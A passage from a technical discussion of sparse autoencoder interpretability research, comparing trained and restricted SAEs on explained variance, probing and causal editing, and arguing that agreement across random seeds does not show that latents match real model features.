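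| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones. Across all their models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. But many of the gaps are small, and explanation scores barely differed, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder was kept near its initial values.

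That last SAE is also less random than it sounds. A decoder vector $d$ with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction $w$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $w$. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to $w$. The latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature by tilting towards it. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers that maximum to 0.31, yet probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so the benchmarks don't depend much on this freedom.

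These SAEs should show low agreement across seeds. Even if two runs with unrelated starting directions both tilt fully towards the same feature, the cosine between their latents is only about $0.6^2 = 0.36$. By comparison, ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at the same layer reached a PW-MCC of 0.74 in Song and colleagues' experiments. The low agreement is a prediction, because Korznikov and colleagues did not compare dictionaries across seeds. The check would fail if both runs started from the same weights, because the shared starting direction alone would add $0.8^2 = 0.64$ to the cosine.

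### Agreement on the wrong dictionary

These controls don't rule out an error that occurs in every run. For example, too few active latents can tilt an SAE's decoder vectors by the same angle each time, as in the earlier two-feature example.

Agreement can also rise without the dictionaries becoming more accurate. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on data with 800 true features. They divided the features into progressively more groups, and each data point drew eight features from a single group. As the number of groups increased from one to 100, PW-MCC rose slightly, from 0.621 to 0.665, while recovery of the true features stayed near 0.74. Agreement was highest with 100 groups, even though the eight features in each group were then always active together and couldn't be separated by their pattern of activity.

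Good reconstruction does not rule out a shared error either. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Runs with different seeds could well agree on the common features and all miss the rest, though the experiment did not test this.

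Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found an even more complete failure with the L1-penalised ReLU design. The data contained 256 features in 64 dimensions, and each of ten settings had 20 runs with different initial weights. All 200 runs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but in every setting they recovered an average of 3.6% of the features or less. Doubling the training length in one setting made no difference.

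Final losses in each setting agreed to three decimal places across seeds. This shows that the runs failed to the same degree, but not that they learned the same dictionary, because many different dictionaries can have the same loss. Plascencia did not match the dictionaries across seeds. The saved weights are public and dictionaries this small would take seconds to match, so it would be easy to check whether the runs had learned the same wrong directions.

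Selecting for reproducibility does not reliably improve other measures of quality. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled SAE did better than a standard SAE on probing with one latent (0.673 vs. 0.656) and on explanations (0.850 vs. 0.818), but slightly worse on two tests of targeted interventions.

High agreement between independently initialized runs can show that a latent is not an accident of its starting weights, but not that it matches a feature the model uses, because the runs share a training objective, a sparsity level and usually the data order. Testing for that match requires changing those shared choices, or intervening on the latent and measuring the effect on the model's output. A latent with low agreement may still match a real feature, since the feature may be rare or the SAE may lack the capacity to learn it in every run.
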